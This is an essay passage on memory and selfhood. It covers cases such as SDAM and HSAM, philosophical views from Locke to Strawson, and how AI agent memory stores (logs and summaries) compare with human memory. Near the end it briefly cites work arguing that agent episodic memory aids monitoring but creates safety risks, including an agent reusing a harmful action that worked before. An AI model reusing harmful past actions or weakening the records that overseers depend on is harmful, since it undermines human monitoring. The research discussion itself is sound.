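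Klein recounts an objection to Locke from the philosopher Thomas Reid. A boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be an officer who remembers the flogging, and later a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But by the same test he can't be the boy, because he doesn't remember the flogging.

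A defender of Locke can avoid this contradiction by requiring only a chain of overlapping memories. The general then counts as the same person as the boy because the officer links them. But if remembering means reliving, McKinnon has no memories to form a chain, so she is not the woman who married Eric Green in 1981, which few people would accept. The natural reply is to count other connections to the past, such as facts she knows because she was there, but then the theory no longer requires reliving.

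No experiment could establish whether McKinnon is numerically the same person as the bride. Klein warns that explaining why people feel they are the same person does not show that they are. But SDAM makes it harder to defend defining identity in terms of reliving the past, since that definition would imply that a healthy woman has no past of her own.

### Forming a self without reliving

Adults with amnesia cannot show whether people need to relive events to form a self-concept, because they had ordinary memories when they formed theirs. K.C., for example, might have learned that he was stubborn by thinking back over his arguments, and kept that conclusion after he lost the memories. Someone with SDAM can't have learned about herself this way if she has never been able to relive anything.

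She could have drawn her conclusions as she went along. Klein describes trait knowledge as a set of summaries based on how the person has behaved, which lets her answer questions about herself without thinking of any particular occasion. A running average works similarly. If a is the average of the first n − 1 readings and x is the next reading, the new average is

a + (x − a) ÷ n

If a girl's shyness averaged 4 out of 10 at her first nine parties and was 9 at the tenth, her new average is 4 + (9 − 4) ÷ 10, or 4.5. She can calculate this from the old average, the number of parties and a memory of the latest one. After twelve hours, people with SDAM still remembered the hospital tour well, so they would remember a party long enough to draw a conclusion from it.

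A summary is hard to correct without the memories behind it. If the girl learns at thirty that she was partly deaf as a child, she might want to know whether she was ever shy or just couldn't hear what people were saying. She might be able to tell if she could relive the parties, but not from the summary alone. Reliving events could therefore help a person revise her self-concept even if she doesn't need it to form one.

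This use of SDAM assumes that the condition is lifelong, and people with SDAM would have difficulty knowing whether it is. Even if it is, an infant with SDAM might use unconscious memories of events to form her first ideas about herself. Brons similarly argues that a child who lacks imagery from birth could learn a word like "table" because her memories of tables needn't be conscious. At most, then, SDAM shows that a person can form a self-concept without consciously reliving events, not that she can do so without storing any.

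Jill Price says that in many ways her memory is her sense of self. She may be right about herself, but it wouldn't follow that memories are part of every self. A philosopher could reserve the word "self" for beings who relive their past, but that would only change what the word means. McKinnon would still have opinions, loyalties and plans, and we would need another word for whatever has them.

### Living without a story

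The philosopher Marya Schechtman holds that a person creates her identity by forming a story of her life. Galen Strawson opposes this idea in his 2004 essay *Against Narrativity*. He quotes her sentence with the word "only" added in square brackets, which rules out any other way of creating an identity. He also quotes her as saying that people need an explicit narrative "to develop fully as a person", so someone without a narrative could still be a person, though a less developed one. Neither statement requires people to relive the events in their stories.

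Strawson separates two claims that writers on narrative often combine, and rejects both. One is that people normally experience their lives as stories, and the other is that they need to do so to live well. A person who experiences her life as a story, in his sense, must look for some pattern or unity in its events, not just be able to list them in order. She must perhaps also think of her life as a recognised kind of story, such as a quest.

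Strawson bases his case on a difference in temperament. "Diachronic" people naturally feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future, while "Episodic" people, including Strawson, do not. He knows that he is the same human being who lived through his childhood, but he doesn't feel that the self he is aware of now was there. Henry James felt similarly about one of his early books, which he thought of as the work of "quite another person".

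The term "Episodic" is confusing because someone who is Episodic in Strawson's sense can have episodic memories. Strawson remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up to meet him, yet he doesn't feel that it happened to the self he is now. He says this can be so even when a memory brings back emotion. He insists that poor memory "has nothing to do with Episodicity", and cites the novelist John Updike, who had a powerful memory but always felt that he was just beginning. People with SDAM don't relive past events, and may or may not identify with their earlier selves.

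| Person or group | Relives past events | Feels that the earlier self was her or him |
|---|---|---|
| Diachronic people with ordinary memory | Yes | Yes |
| Episodic people such as Strawson | Sometimes | Rarely |
| People with SDAM | No | Untested; McKinnon says a family wedding "doesn't feel like something I did" |
| R.B., for events before his accident | Yes | Not at first |
| Jill Price | Yes | Unclear; she describes many earlier selves |

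R.B., a patient whom Klein studied with the philosopher Shaun Nichols, provides evidence that a person can relive the past without identifying with it. After a severe head injury, he could recollect events from his life but did not feel that the memories belonged to him. According to Brons, R.B. did feel that memories of events after the accident were his, and he gradually regained that feeling for the earlier ones. His case makes Strawson's description of himself easier to believe, though R.B.'s detachment came from an injury rather than from temperament.

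Strawson may not be a perfect example of an Episodic person with a good memory. The user gs24429, presumably Strawson himself, added "although very few and very thin" to a copy of his essay on PhilArchive, on the page where he discusses remembering his past from the inside. If the comment describes his own memories, he may be closer to SDAM than the essay implies. Updike's case would still support the distinction, but the only evidence for it is what Updike wrote about himself.

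Strawson's distinction between the human being and the self also helps explain D.B.'s puzzling answer. D.B. was sure that he had lived a long life but not that he was the same person. An Episodic person might say the same. If D.B. meant his answer in this way, he believed that the human being had persisted but doubted that the self had.

### Whether people live well without one

Strawson thinks the past can shape people without their thinking about it. A musician's playing depends on years of practice, but she doesn't have to remember any practice sessions while she plays. He thinks moral development works the same way. This account suits people with SDAM at least as well as it suits Episodic people. McKinnon, for example, could have become patient or brave through experiences she can't relive.

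His evidence that Episodic people flourish is weaker. He relies on his own experience and on a list of writers, including Montaigne and Virginia Woolf, whom he classifies as Episodic from their work. Mackenzie and Poltera's *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (2010) objects that he gives no other argument that a strongly Episodic life can go well. It offers Elyn Saks's memoir of schizophrenia as evidence that it can't. Saks describes feeling her centre give way during her first psychotic episode, with moments of time following one another at random.

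Mackenzie and Poltera defend their use of Saks's illness by pointing out that psychologists often learn about normal minds from abnormal ones. This works best when an illness removes the ability being studied and little else. Saks also had delusions and hallucinations, and her sights, sounds and thoughts stopped fitting together from one moment to the next. Strawson describes nothing like this, and neither do people with SDAM. Saks's suffering shows that people need some coherence in their experience, but not that they need to identify with who they were twenty years ago.

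*Spectator to One's Own Life* argues that a life without this kind of identification would probably be fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. A man who doesn't feel that he made a promise may not feel bound by it, but he can still know that he made it and that other people are relying on him. Mackenzie and Poltera report that Strawson thinks Episodic people can keep promises, be loyal and take responsibility for what they have done. McKinnon had been married for about 35 years when WIRED profiled her, though she couldn't relive any of it. Her marriage makes it hard to argue that people must relive their commitments to honour them, though it doesn't prove that she has integrity.

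Mackenzie and Poltera also defend a milder view than the one Strawson attacks. They think a self-narrative is mostly an implicit framework that people use to make sense of their histories, actions and plans, and that people don't need to see their lives as stories or keep reliving the past. McKinnon probably has such a framework, and perhaps Strawson does too. This makes the milder view more plausible, but few healthy adults could be counterexamples to it.

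Some people with SDAM do see their lives as stories, and Sadie Dingfelder says that hers is coherent. Strawson notes, however, that a forgetful person who naturally looks for patterns may unknowingly change the facts to make a coherent story out of limited material. As a child, McKinnon made up stories about her past because she thought everyone did. A coherent life story therefore shows that someone with SDAM can construct one, but other people would have to confirm that it is true.

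### The argument from HSAM

If remembering one's past makes a self more unified, remembering far more of it might be expected to make the self more unified still. HSAM appears to be a counterexample:

1. If remembering more of the past made a self more unified, people with HSAM would have more unified selves than other people.
2. They do not.
3. So remembering more of the past does not make a self more unified.

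Someone with HSAM should meet Locke's memory test for personal identity especially well. If Reid's general had HSAM, he might remember being flogged as a boy for robbing an orchard, and the contradiction would not arise. Yet Price, who remembers thousands of earlier days, describes many past selves and says that she has no story.

Almost all the evidence for the second premise comes from Price, and her co-written memoir is ambiguous about it. She also has other traits that might explain her difficulty. Pierce (2025), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory as Reminiscence*, summarises Price's results from the original case study. Price did far better than average on memory tests that supplied a structure for the material, but worse than average when she had to organise it herself, as in learning a list of words. She also did badly on tests of abstract reasoning. People have to organise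 their own life stories, so Price might have struggled to make one even with an ordinary memory.

She is also not typical of people with HSAM, since most of those in the 2012 group did not find their memories a burden. Nobody seems to have asked them whether they feel like one person or many, so the second premise is unproven for the group. There is also no evidence that their selves are more unified.

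Pierce compares HSAM to reminiscence, the everyday activity of recalling one's past, and concludes that people with HSAM have the same kind of experience but can recall far more. He uses five dimensions that Jeffrey Webster and Barbara Haight proposed in 1995: how spontaneous, structured, and frequent the recall is, how much people use it to evaluate their lives, and how much of life it covers. HSAM resembles ordinary reminiscence in being spontaneous and frequent and in covering the person's life haphazardly. It is more structured in that people with HSAM seem to file their memories by date.

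The main difference concerns evaluation. Webster and Haight thought that people make moderate use of reminiscence to take stock of their lives. Pierce thinks that the extra memories in HSAM are mostly about where and when things happened, with little about why. A person could have many such memories without understanding their life any better. Pierce describes an early case, Daniel McCartney, whom W. D. Henkle wrote about in 1871. Given the date 15 March 1840, McCartney said that it was a Sunday, the weather was sloppy but warm, and the boys in his family had helped a neighbour drive home a cow with a young calf.

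But the tests may have encouraged answers like this. When a researcher names a date and asks what happened, people tend to mention the weekday, the weather and what they did. Even so, some of Price's answers contain reasons. Asked about 27 April 1994, she said she was in Florida because her family had called her there to say goodbye to her grandmother, who they thought was dying. Pierce also knows of no report that people with HSAM use their memories to find more meaning or purpose in their lives. The lack of reports is weak evidence that they don't, because researchers have seldom looked. He regards it as a subject for future research and does not doubt their interest in such questions or their ability to explore them.

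If Pierce is right that HSAM memories are of the ordinary kind, the first premise becomes more plausible. If they were more like database entries, their failure to unify a self would be little evidence about ordinary memories. But most of what people with HSAM remember and others forget is of the cow-and-calf kind, so a defender of memory can still reject the premise by replying that ordinary memory already supplies what a self needs.

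The argument from HSAM therefore works only against the claim that more memory always makes a self more unified. Few philosophers or psychologists have said exactly that, though anyone who thinks a self is built out of memories might naturally assume it. Someone who thinks a self needs only a few important memories can accept the argument's conclusion.

### How defenders of memory can reply

A defender of the view that selfhood depends on remembering can point out that people with SDAM still have some memory for events, such as the ones that DR put in order. Perhaps a self requires memory of particular events, whether or not the person relives them.

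This is a reasonable reply, but it gives up the version of the claim that SDAM was supposed to test, because knowing that something happened is much less than the re-experiencing Tulving had in mind. The new version is also harder to refute. K.C. remembered no events at all, but he had formed his self-concept before he lost those memories. People with SDAM have apparently never been able to relive events, but they remember some facts about them. A clear counterexample would be someone who had never remembered an event in any form but still had a self-concept. If Brons is right that children learn words from unconscious memories of hearing them, such a person might not learn enough language to describe herself.

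Defenders of narrative reply differently, arguing that a person can build her life story from facts. She may know that she left the church because she disagreed with it, and that this upset her father, without being able to picture her leaving or his reaction. This answers the objection that SDAM poses to Schechtman's view by allowing that a narrative doesn't require reliving the past.

Such a story may still be the person's own even if, like the military veteran's, it came largely from family and friends. Everyone depends on others for the story of their early childhood, and Mackenzie and Poltera hold that people become aware of themselves as selves through their relations with others. Whether the person can question the story seems to matter more than who supplied it. The veteran could compare what his wife said with what a friend said, but he couldn't check either account against a memory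 of his own.

Selfhood might also come in degrees, in which case McKinnon would have a self, but less of one than people who can relive their past. Mackenzie and Poltera suggest one way this claim could be wrong when they accuse Schechtman of blurring the difference between having an identity and being autonomous, which requires much more. A person who can't explain how her life led to her present values may be less able to govern it, but she doesn't have less of an identity.

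Anyone who argues that McKinnon has less of a self has to say what she has less of besides memories, since a lack of memories is already her diagnosis. Nothing in her history suggests a shortage of convictions, lasting relationships or knowledge of her own character. The best answer is probably familiarity with her earlier selves. McKinnon recognises the girl in her yearbook photograph but has no sense of what it was like to be her, whereas most people of sixty have at least some idea of what it was like to be eighteen.

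## What the cases suggest about AI agents with memory

Susie McKinnon knows the facts of her life but cannot relive any of it. Some AI agents are a little like her, because they store a short description of themselves and no record of what they have done. Others store every interaction and seem more like people with HSAM. The likeness is only partial, but it allows experiments that nobody could do on a person, since a programmer can delete one memory store and leave the rest alone.

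### Where an agent's past can be

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which is how ChatGPT writes its replies. An agent is a program that uses such a model to carry out tasks, often in many steps and with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Information about an agent's past can be stored in four places.

| Store | What it contains | How long it lasts |
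|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | General knowledge and habits of writing, in billions of numbers that training has adjusted | Until someone trains the model again |
| Current context | The text in front of the model, such as its instructions and the conversation so far | Usually until the task or conversation ends |
| Episode log | Records of particular past interactions or actions | Until a person or program deletes it |
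| Profile summary | General statements about the agent or its user, without the events behind them | Until a person or program rewrites it |

The model can use a log or a summary only when other software copies text from it into the context. The model's weights normally stay the same while the agent works, so an agent with neither a log nor a summary keeps nothing from one job to the next.

Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that agents need something like episodic memory, with five properties. It should last, be available for explicit reasoning, form after a single exposure, concern a particular occasion, and include circumstances such as when and why the event happened. Human semantic memory has only the first two. A language model's context window has all of them except the first. Retraining the model's weights produces lasting changes but is a poor way to learn from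 a single event, and databases of stored text often leave out how each entry came about. Pink and colleagues concluded that no method then in use had all five properties.

Pink and colleagues list five properties they want an agent's memory to have. Re-experiencing is not one of them, although Tulving came to think it essential to episodic memory, so a system could have all five without reliving anything. A woman with SDAM who can say when, where and why she got married already has much of what Pink and colleagues want for an agent.

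### Writing, searching and summarising a log

*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential early design for agent memory. The researchers ran 25 characters in a simulated town, Smallville, using the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most memory systems that search a log still use the Smallville scoring scheme.

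Each character started with a one-paragraph description. John Lin, for example, was a pharmacist who loved to help people. The software split this description into the character's first memories, then added a line to the log for each thing the character did or observed, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". Each line included the times when the software created it and last retrieved it.

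The log soon grew too long for the model to read at once. The software therefore gave each record a score and copied the highest-scoring ones into the context:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the record. Importance is the model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how poignant the event was. Cleaning a room got 2 and asking a crush on a date got 8. Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. The software rescales all three to between 0 and 1 before adding them, so they count equally.

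Two or three times a day, when the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, the software also produced what the researchers called reflections. It gave the model the latest 100 records and prompted it for the three questions that could best be answered from them. It then retrieved records relevant to those questions and prompted the model for five insights, with the numbers of the records that supported them. One insight was that a student called Klaus Mueller was dedicated to his research. The software added these insights to the log, so later reflections could build on them. At intervals, it also summarized records about a character's traits, occupation and recent progress in a short self-description for use in many later prompts.

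Recency depends on when the software last retrieved a record, so a record it retrieves often stays easy to find. Rehearsal would explain HSAM in roughly the same way. But a record the software never retrieves only falls in the ranking, whereas a person may entirely lose a memory they never recall.

### "Are you patient?"

Suppose an agent answers messages for a bicycle shop, and a customer asks the agent whether it is patient. Its log contains four records.

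| Record | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained a refund form to the same customer five times | 200 | 6 | 0.80 | 1.63 |
| Ended a chat after two unclear messages | 24 | 5 | 0.70 | 2.16 |
| Updated the opening hours | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Helped a customer report a stolen bicycle | 100 | 9 | 0.30 | 1.55 |

The refund record has a recency of 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This is the lowest of the four, so it rescales to 0. Its importance rescales to (6 − 1) ÷ (9 − 1), or 0.63. Its relevance is the highest of the four, so it rescales to 1, which brings the total to 1.63. The chat that ended early is less relevant but more recent, and scores 2.16.

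If the software copies the top two records into the context, the model might reply, "Usually. I explained a refund form five times last week, though I cut a chat short yesterday." If it copies only one, the only record in the context will be the chat the model cut short, and the model may well reply that it isn't patient. Retrieving that record also makes it count as recent again, so it would score even higher if another customer asked the next day.

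Suppose the agent has no log, only a summary: "Polite, careful with money, patient with customers." It will probably answer yes every time. If the customer asks for an example, the agent has none to give and may invent one. It also can't find out that the summary was written before the chat it cut short.

An agent that answers from its log has better support for its answer, but the answer depends on which records the software happens to retrieve. An agent that answers from a summary is more consistent, but its answers are harder to check. People with amnesia who rate their own traits consistently without recalling any events are much like the agent that uses a summary.

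### How far the likeness goes

Like someone with SDAM, an agent with only a profile summary can give general facts about itself but not recount an episode in detail. People with SDAM usually know more about particular events than such an agent does, though, especially soon after the events happen. An agent with only a list of traits is closer to K.C., who could not recall any event. An agent that keeps a full log for a day or so and then reduces it to a few dated facts would be a better model of SDAM.

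A full log resembles HSAM because a cue can bring back a particular day. Software can look up 12 April in a log, much as a researcher can ask Jill Price what happened on that date. Searching a log by meaning is a little like a song on the radio bringing back a memory. But a log can keep every word of a conversation, whereas people with HSAM forget most of what happens to them, even on days they remember.

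Accurate records don't guarantee an accurate account. In Smallville, the character Tom remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but didn't know whether there was a party, because the software had retrieved one record and missed another. Another character, Yuriko, said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*. Her answer apparently drew on the model's training data about the eighteenth-century economist. People with HSAM can also mix outside suggestions into their memories, though Yuriko's mistake came from the model's weights rather than from anything she had been told.

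### Removing parts of the memory

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the Smallville researchers interviewed each character with some of its memory switched off, asking questions such as "Give an introduction of yourself". They also had crowdworkers write answers in character. Then 100 people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for rating video-game players.

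| Version | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full memory | 29.89 |
| No reflections | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Human crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| No observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

On TrueSkill's usual settings, the three-point gap between the top two versions means the full version would win about seven in ten comparisons between them. Without reflections, Maria could not suggest a birthday present for Wolfgang, despite having a record of many conversations with him. With reflections, she suggested books about mathematical music composition. Her log already contained the evidence, but the model drew the conclusion only after the software prompted it to generalise. A more capable model might generalise without the prompt.

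The experiment did not test a version that kept the reflections but removed the observations, which would most resemble SDAM. The judges rated how believable the characters were, and a character can be believable even when it contradicts what it said the day before.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) came closer to comparing a full record with a summary. The researchers simulated 1,052 American adults, each of whom had spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions. A language model read material about each person, then predicted their Big Five personality scores and their answers to 150 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers first used OpenAI's GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model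 from Anthropic. The table gives the newer results.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers correct | Correlation with Big Five scores |
|---|---|---|
| A short self-description written by the person | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.73 |
| Interview with 80% removed at random | 67.1% | 0.80 |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 0.82 |
| Full interview | 69.4% | 0.83 |
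| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 |

On the survey, the summary kept 91% of the full interview's advantage over demographic facts, and the shortened interview kept 74%. People answer somewhat differently when asked again two weeks later, so their own consistency is a fairer standard than 100%. By that standard, the full interview scored about 87%. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) quotes an 85% figure for interview-based agents.

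A model can therefore predict someone's opinions and traits almost as well from a summary as from everything they said. The summary's form evidently matters less than how much information goes into it. The bullet points came from about 6,500 words of interview, while the short self-description, also a summary, did no better than demographic facts.

This is weaker evidence about episodic memory than it may seem, because the interviews included opinions and general facts as well as events, and the summary could still include events such as "Married twice". The comparison mainly tested whether people's exact words matter. The survey also asks about attitudes, which are semantic, so episodes might matter more for other predictions. None of the material helped predict individual choices in games played for real money, where Park and colleagues' predictions from interviews were no better than assuming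 that everyone would make the average choice.

### What a summary loses

Small omissions can matter when an agent has to follow instructions. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) finds that, in long conversations, stored chunks of the original conversation work better than records a model has extracted from it. In one example, a user asks for type hints "everywhere" in some code (type hints are labels that show what kind of data each part handles). A model summarises this as a preference for "a consistent code style with type hints". The summary includes the user's preference for type hints but omits the requirement to use them in every part of the code.

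Designers know about this risk. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tells its model that "missing a fact means it's lost forever". *Beyond the Context Window* (2026) asks its model for dates, emotional states and specific details over general statements, and for narratives about subjects such as "identity and self-acceptance journeys". A store built this way is between a log and a summary. It also reflects its designers' view of which parts of a life matter, so it may not suit a user who talks mainly about practical subjects such as plumbing.

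Repeated summarising makes the problem worse. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how stored knowledge drifts from the original record as a model keeps condensing it. "Was short with one rude customer" might become "sometimes short with customers" and then "impatient". The paper measures this drift by comparing the current memory with an unaltered reference record. An agent can make this comparison only if it has kept its log.

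### Whether memory makes an agent's character steadier

Many designers expect memory to keep an agent's character stable. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes systems that turn interactions into lasting traits so that the agent behaves consistently. Their expectation resembles the psychologists' claim that remembering the past keeps a self coherent.

*Elder-Sim* (2026) simulates older people for purposes such as clinical training, and tests whether each simulated person gives consistent answers when the same personality measures are repeated. Persistent memory alone did not materially improve consistency. The paper suggests that extra memories can even make answers more variable, because the model has more material to retrieve and more ways to interpret it. The resulting characters may "remember facts but behave inconsistently". The paper proposes giving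 the agent a fixed set of beliefs and traits that take priority over its memories.

In the bicycle-shop example, a hundred more records would make it easier to find support for either answer. But *Elder-Sim* tested only one kind of simulation, and its explanation is a hypothesis. Memory might help more in an agent that retrieved a balanced sample of its past behaviour, or counted how often it had been patient.

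*Layered Mutability* (2026) separates the effects of a summary and a log more directly. Changing two sentences of an agent's self-description changed its answers by about 0.73 to 0.77 on a measure of difference in wording. Adding 50 memories made little further difference. This suggests that a short description can have more influence than many episodes, but the first change had left little room for the score to rise, and two answers can differ greatly in wording while expressing the same character. When the researchers restored the original description but kept the 50 memories, the answers did not return to what they had been. The memories may have preserved the new character, or they may only have changed what the answers were about.

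General statements about a user can also affect an agent's behaviour in tasks where they are irrelevant. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, stored preferences such as impatience or a dislike of spending money, then gave agents professional tasks to which those preferences did not apply. The agents had to choose settings for other software, and their choices got worse at rates of 38% to 83% across eight models, compared with 5% to 12% when the stored memories were neutral. The researchers refined their 105 scenarios to provoke this fault, so it is probably less common in ordinary use. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) found that stored information about users shifted models' stated reasoning by about 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations on questions without a checkable answer.

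These results resemble the case of the woman with SDAM who knows that she disliked camping but not that the rain was the reason. A note that the user is "impatient" leaves out the occasion that prompted it, so a model can easily apply it too widely. A record that the user got annoyed with a slow website last Tuesday would make it clearer when the information is relevant, though a model could overgeneralise from that too.

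### Episodic memory in artificial agents

Researchers have also built artificial versions of episodic memory to learn about the biological kind. In *Elements of episodic memory*, Boyle and Blomkvist (2024) review AI systems inspired by episodic memory and find that they share some of its key features but differ from it in important ways. The systems seem to have advantages in making strategic decisions, learning quickly, navigating, exploring and acting over long periods. Boyle and Blomkvist propose using them to compare theories of what episodic memory is for, but say this approach needs further validation.

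Artificial systems are useful here because researchers can remove one kind of memory and leave the rest intact, which rarely happens in a brain injury. But the reported advantages of memory in these systems are closer to Susan Bluck's directive function than to her self function. If a program navigates better with a record of past routes, that is evidence that such records are useful, but it has little bearing on whether anyone needs them to have a self.

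In *Synthesizing the temporal self*, Prescott and Dominey (2024) consider robots with artificial autobiographical memory. They suggest that a young child already experiences a persisting self, and that this may support the experience of remembering rather than result from it. If they are right, adding a log to a robot would not be enough for it to experience remembering, because it would have no such sense of self.

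DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that episodic memory could help users monitor, understand and control an agent by keeping a record of what it has done, but that such a broadly useful ability will also bring significant new risks. He proposes four principles for developing this ability safely. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses new safety risks*, a LessWrong post, explains that the ability is useful because an agent can recall a successful episode and copy it, or combine parts of several episodes to deal with something new. The agent could presumably do the same with a harmful action that had worked before.

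A profile summary would be a poor substitute for a log in monitoring an agent. "Careful with customers' money" might fairly describe how an agent handled 999 payments out of 1,000, but an investigator would want to see the one it handled carelessly.

### From agents to people

An agent can describe itself consistently without storing any episodes, as the bicycle-shop agent with a summary would. It might not even need the summary, because training gives a model its own habits. The Smallville characters tended to be polite and formal, even with their own families, and *Generative Agents* suggests that this may have come from the model's training. Such consistency fits the argument from SDAM that a person can have a self-concept without reliving her past, but adds little support to it. A programmer can write "patient" in a file without the agent having learned anything about itself, and repeating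 the word consistently is much less than having a self-concept.

Storing more episodes also doesn't necessarily make an agent more coherent. The same might be true of people with HSAM, since the *Elder-Sim* result suggests that each additional memory could support a slightly different view of oneself. Nobody seems to have tested whether people with HSAM describe themselves less consistently from day to day than other people. They may avoid the problem by drawing general conclusions from their memories, as the Smallville software did.

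No experiment described here shows that an agent relives anything, with or without a log. When software retrieves a record, the model reads it as text, and it could read another agent's record in the same way. An agent's statement that it remembers an event vividly is weak evidence of reliving, because the model learned to write from people who describe their memories that way. McKinnon's reports also have limits, but she did not learn to talk about memory by imitating millions of other people's descriptions.

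An agent's store can also describe a long past when the agent has none, whereas a person has a real past whatever she remembers. A programmer could give a new agent ten years of invented records, and it might describe those years in as much detail as an agent that had worked for ten years. If someone told McKinnon a false story about her wedding, she might believe it too, but she would still have been at the real one.

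A further problem is that a programmer can copy one agent's log into two new agents, giving both the same records of the past. By the simple memory test usually attributed to Locke, both would be the original agent, even though they are two agents and may go on to do different things. People with HSAM and SDAM don't raise this problem, because nobody can copy their memories into someone else.

Deleting an agent's memory store can also remove much more than forgetting removes from a person. If the bicycle-shop agent's weights have not changed, deleting its log and summary would return it to its state before its first customer. McKinnon's marriage would still have shaped how she thinks and behaves even if she forgot every fact about it.
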